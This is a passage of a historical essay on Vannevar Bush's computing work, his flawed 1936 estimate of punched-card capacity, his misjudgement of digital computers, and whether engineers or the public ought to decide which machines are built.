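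The claim that people close to the machines can tell what is possible has better support. The Rockefeller Foundation agreed to pay for the larger analyzer that Bush had described to Warren Weaver in 1933, and Bush's colleagues demonstrated it, still incomplete, in December 1941. According to Owens, the machine weighed almost a hundred tons and was the most important computer in the United States at the end of the war. The master card was another success. The IEEE Computer Society's *Vannevar E. Bush* compares the card to the plan that Howard Aiken persuaded IBM to adopt from 1937, which led in 1944 to the Harvard Mark I, a calculator that followed a program.

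The same lecture contains a bad mistake about what is possible. A standard punched card had 800 positions for holes, and people normally used it to record 80 digits. Bush suggested letting pairs of holes stand for items of information. There are

800 × 799 ÷ 2 = 319,600

possible pairs, and he concluded that one card could hold about 10,000 letters, or three typed pages. He admitted that this would be difficult to use in practice. In fact no one could do it at all, because the pairs are not independent. Suppose a card has only three positions, A, B and C, and a clerk wants to record the pairs AB and BC. The clerk has to punch all three holes, and the card then shows AC as well.

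Each of the card's 800 positions either has a hole or does not, so there are 2⁸⁰⁰ different cards, or about 10²⁴¹. There are 26¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ different texts of 10,000 letters, or about 10¹⁴¹⁵⁰, so nearly all of them would have to share a card with other texts. The 800 positions can hold at most about 170 letters, so Bush's figure was too high by a factor of nearly 60. Bush was a leading expert on calculating machines and was speaking to mathematicians, but a patient outsider with no engineering experience could have found the error by trying the card with three holes.

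### Digital machines

Historians more often criticise Bush for misjudging digital electronics. An analog machine such as the differential analyzer represents a number by a physical quantity, like how far a shaft has turned, while a digital machine represents it by separate digits. In *Inventing the Future* (1998), a review of Zachary's biography in Issues in Science and Technology, Michael Crow wrote that Bush could not accept that computers would be digital.

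Bush later started to design an electronic calculating machine, the Rapid Arithmetical Machine. According to the IEEE Computer Society, he described it in memoranda of 1937 and 1938 that historians have not been able to find. It would have used electronic circuits to add, subtract, multiply and divide, and read both its data and its instructions from punched tape. Unlike later computers, it could not have changed its sequence of steps depending on a result. In 1940 Bush estimated that it could multiply two six-digit numbers in about a fifth of a second. The National Cash Register Company paid for the work, and his team built some of the circuits successfully. The project ended in early 1942, when its engineer, W. P. Overbeck, moved to the atomic bomb programme.

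Bush could therefore tell that an electronic digital machine was possible, but he seems to have missed how important it would become. Owens describes a 1950 meeting at which Samuel Caldwell, who ran MIT's computing centre, told Weaver that the great analyzer was "essentially obsolete". The two men agreed that nobody in 1936 had expected other computers to overtake it so quickly. Bush wrote in his memoirs that he could not have caught up with the new techniques and did not intend to look foolish. The IEEE Computer Society quotes him as saying "Those damn digital computers!"

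This counts against the idea that working closely with machines makes someone a good forecaster. Bush knew a great deal about the analyzer, but he had also spent some twenty years on it and raised large sums for it. An engineer with that kind of experience knows what one sort of machine can do, but can also underestimate a rival sort. Even with his own technology, Bush sometimes had to build a machine to find its limits, as he did with the rapid selector. Politicians and newspaper readers would not necessarily have done better, since Weaver and Caldwell's "nobody" included them too.

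An expert's poor forecast can do more harm when the expert influences funding. In 1943 engineers at the University of Pennsylvania sought government funds for ENIAC, an electronic digital computer. Their proposal called it a "Diff. Analyzer", which suggested a machine of Bush's type. According to the IEEE Computer Society, some people have explained the name as a way to avoid opposition from Bush's associates. If this explanation is right, the engineers who knew most about electronic digital computers felt they had to disguise their project from the established experts on differential analyzers.

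### Deciding what to build

Even a perfect forecaster would have no special right to decide which machines people should have. An engineer can tell a bank whether a photocell could find one cheque among thousands on a roll of film, but whether the bank should then dismiss its filing clerks, and what it would owe them, depends on what people value and who would be harmed. Jackson addressed such a question when he proposed that firms help pay to support displaced workers, and his knowledge of circuits gave him no advantage over the workers in answering it. Bowen made a similar objection to the technocrats, who said much about energy and production but almost nothing about what the production was for.

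In 1936 Bush asked which machines were "really worth developing". He thought mathematicians should help to answer, as much as the people who would use the results. He was talking about scientific instruments, whose users were scientists and engineers. The same reasoning would give readers and librarians a say in the design of a desk library, and factory workers a say in the machines that might replace them, but the lecture does not extend it to these groups.

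Bush addressed public questions more directly in *The Engineer and His Relation to Government* (1937). He argued that the survival of American democracy depended partly on the professions, and on how effectively engineers dealt with government. He thought the country had so many separate engineering and scientific societies that their members' views on public questions went unheard, and he wanted engineers to combine and simplify their societies. He was asking for a stronger voice for engineers, which is compatible with leaving the final decision to voters and their representatives. His position is quite different from Technocracy and from the claim that engineers should control the future of technology.

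Zachary criticizes what Bush did once he had power. During the Second World War, he writes, a small and talented elite made sweeping decisions with little or no oversight, and Bush never stopped admiring what it had achieved. Zachary calls Bush's preference for leaving science policy to "a select few technocrats" unwise and, today, unacceptable. The elite was also narrow, because Bush and his peers did almost nothing to open research or leadership to women and African Americans. In Issues in Science and Technology, Crow made the related complaint that Bush worked out how a nation could do science but not how it could choose which science to do. Senator Harley Kilgore, Bush's main opponent in the 1940s, thought the choice should depend on whether research served economic justice.

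Bush's defenders could reply that the war was an emergency and that the small groups got results. That is a fair defence of secrecy about radar in 1942, but a weak defence of it in peacetime, when there is time to consult the people who will live with the machines. It would also be unfair to attribute all of this to the Bush of 1933. The essay's remarks about the public suggest that he already trusted experts more than most people, but his habit of settling policy in private owed a great deal to the war.
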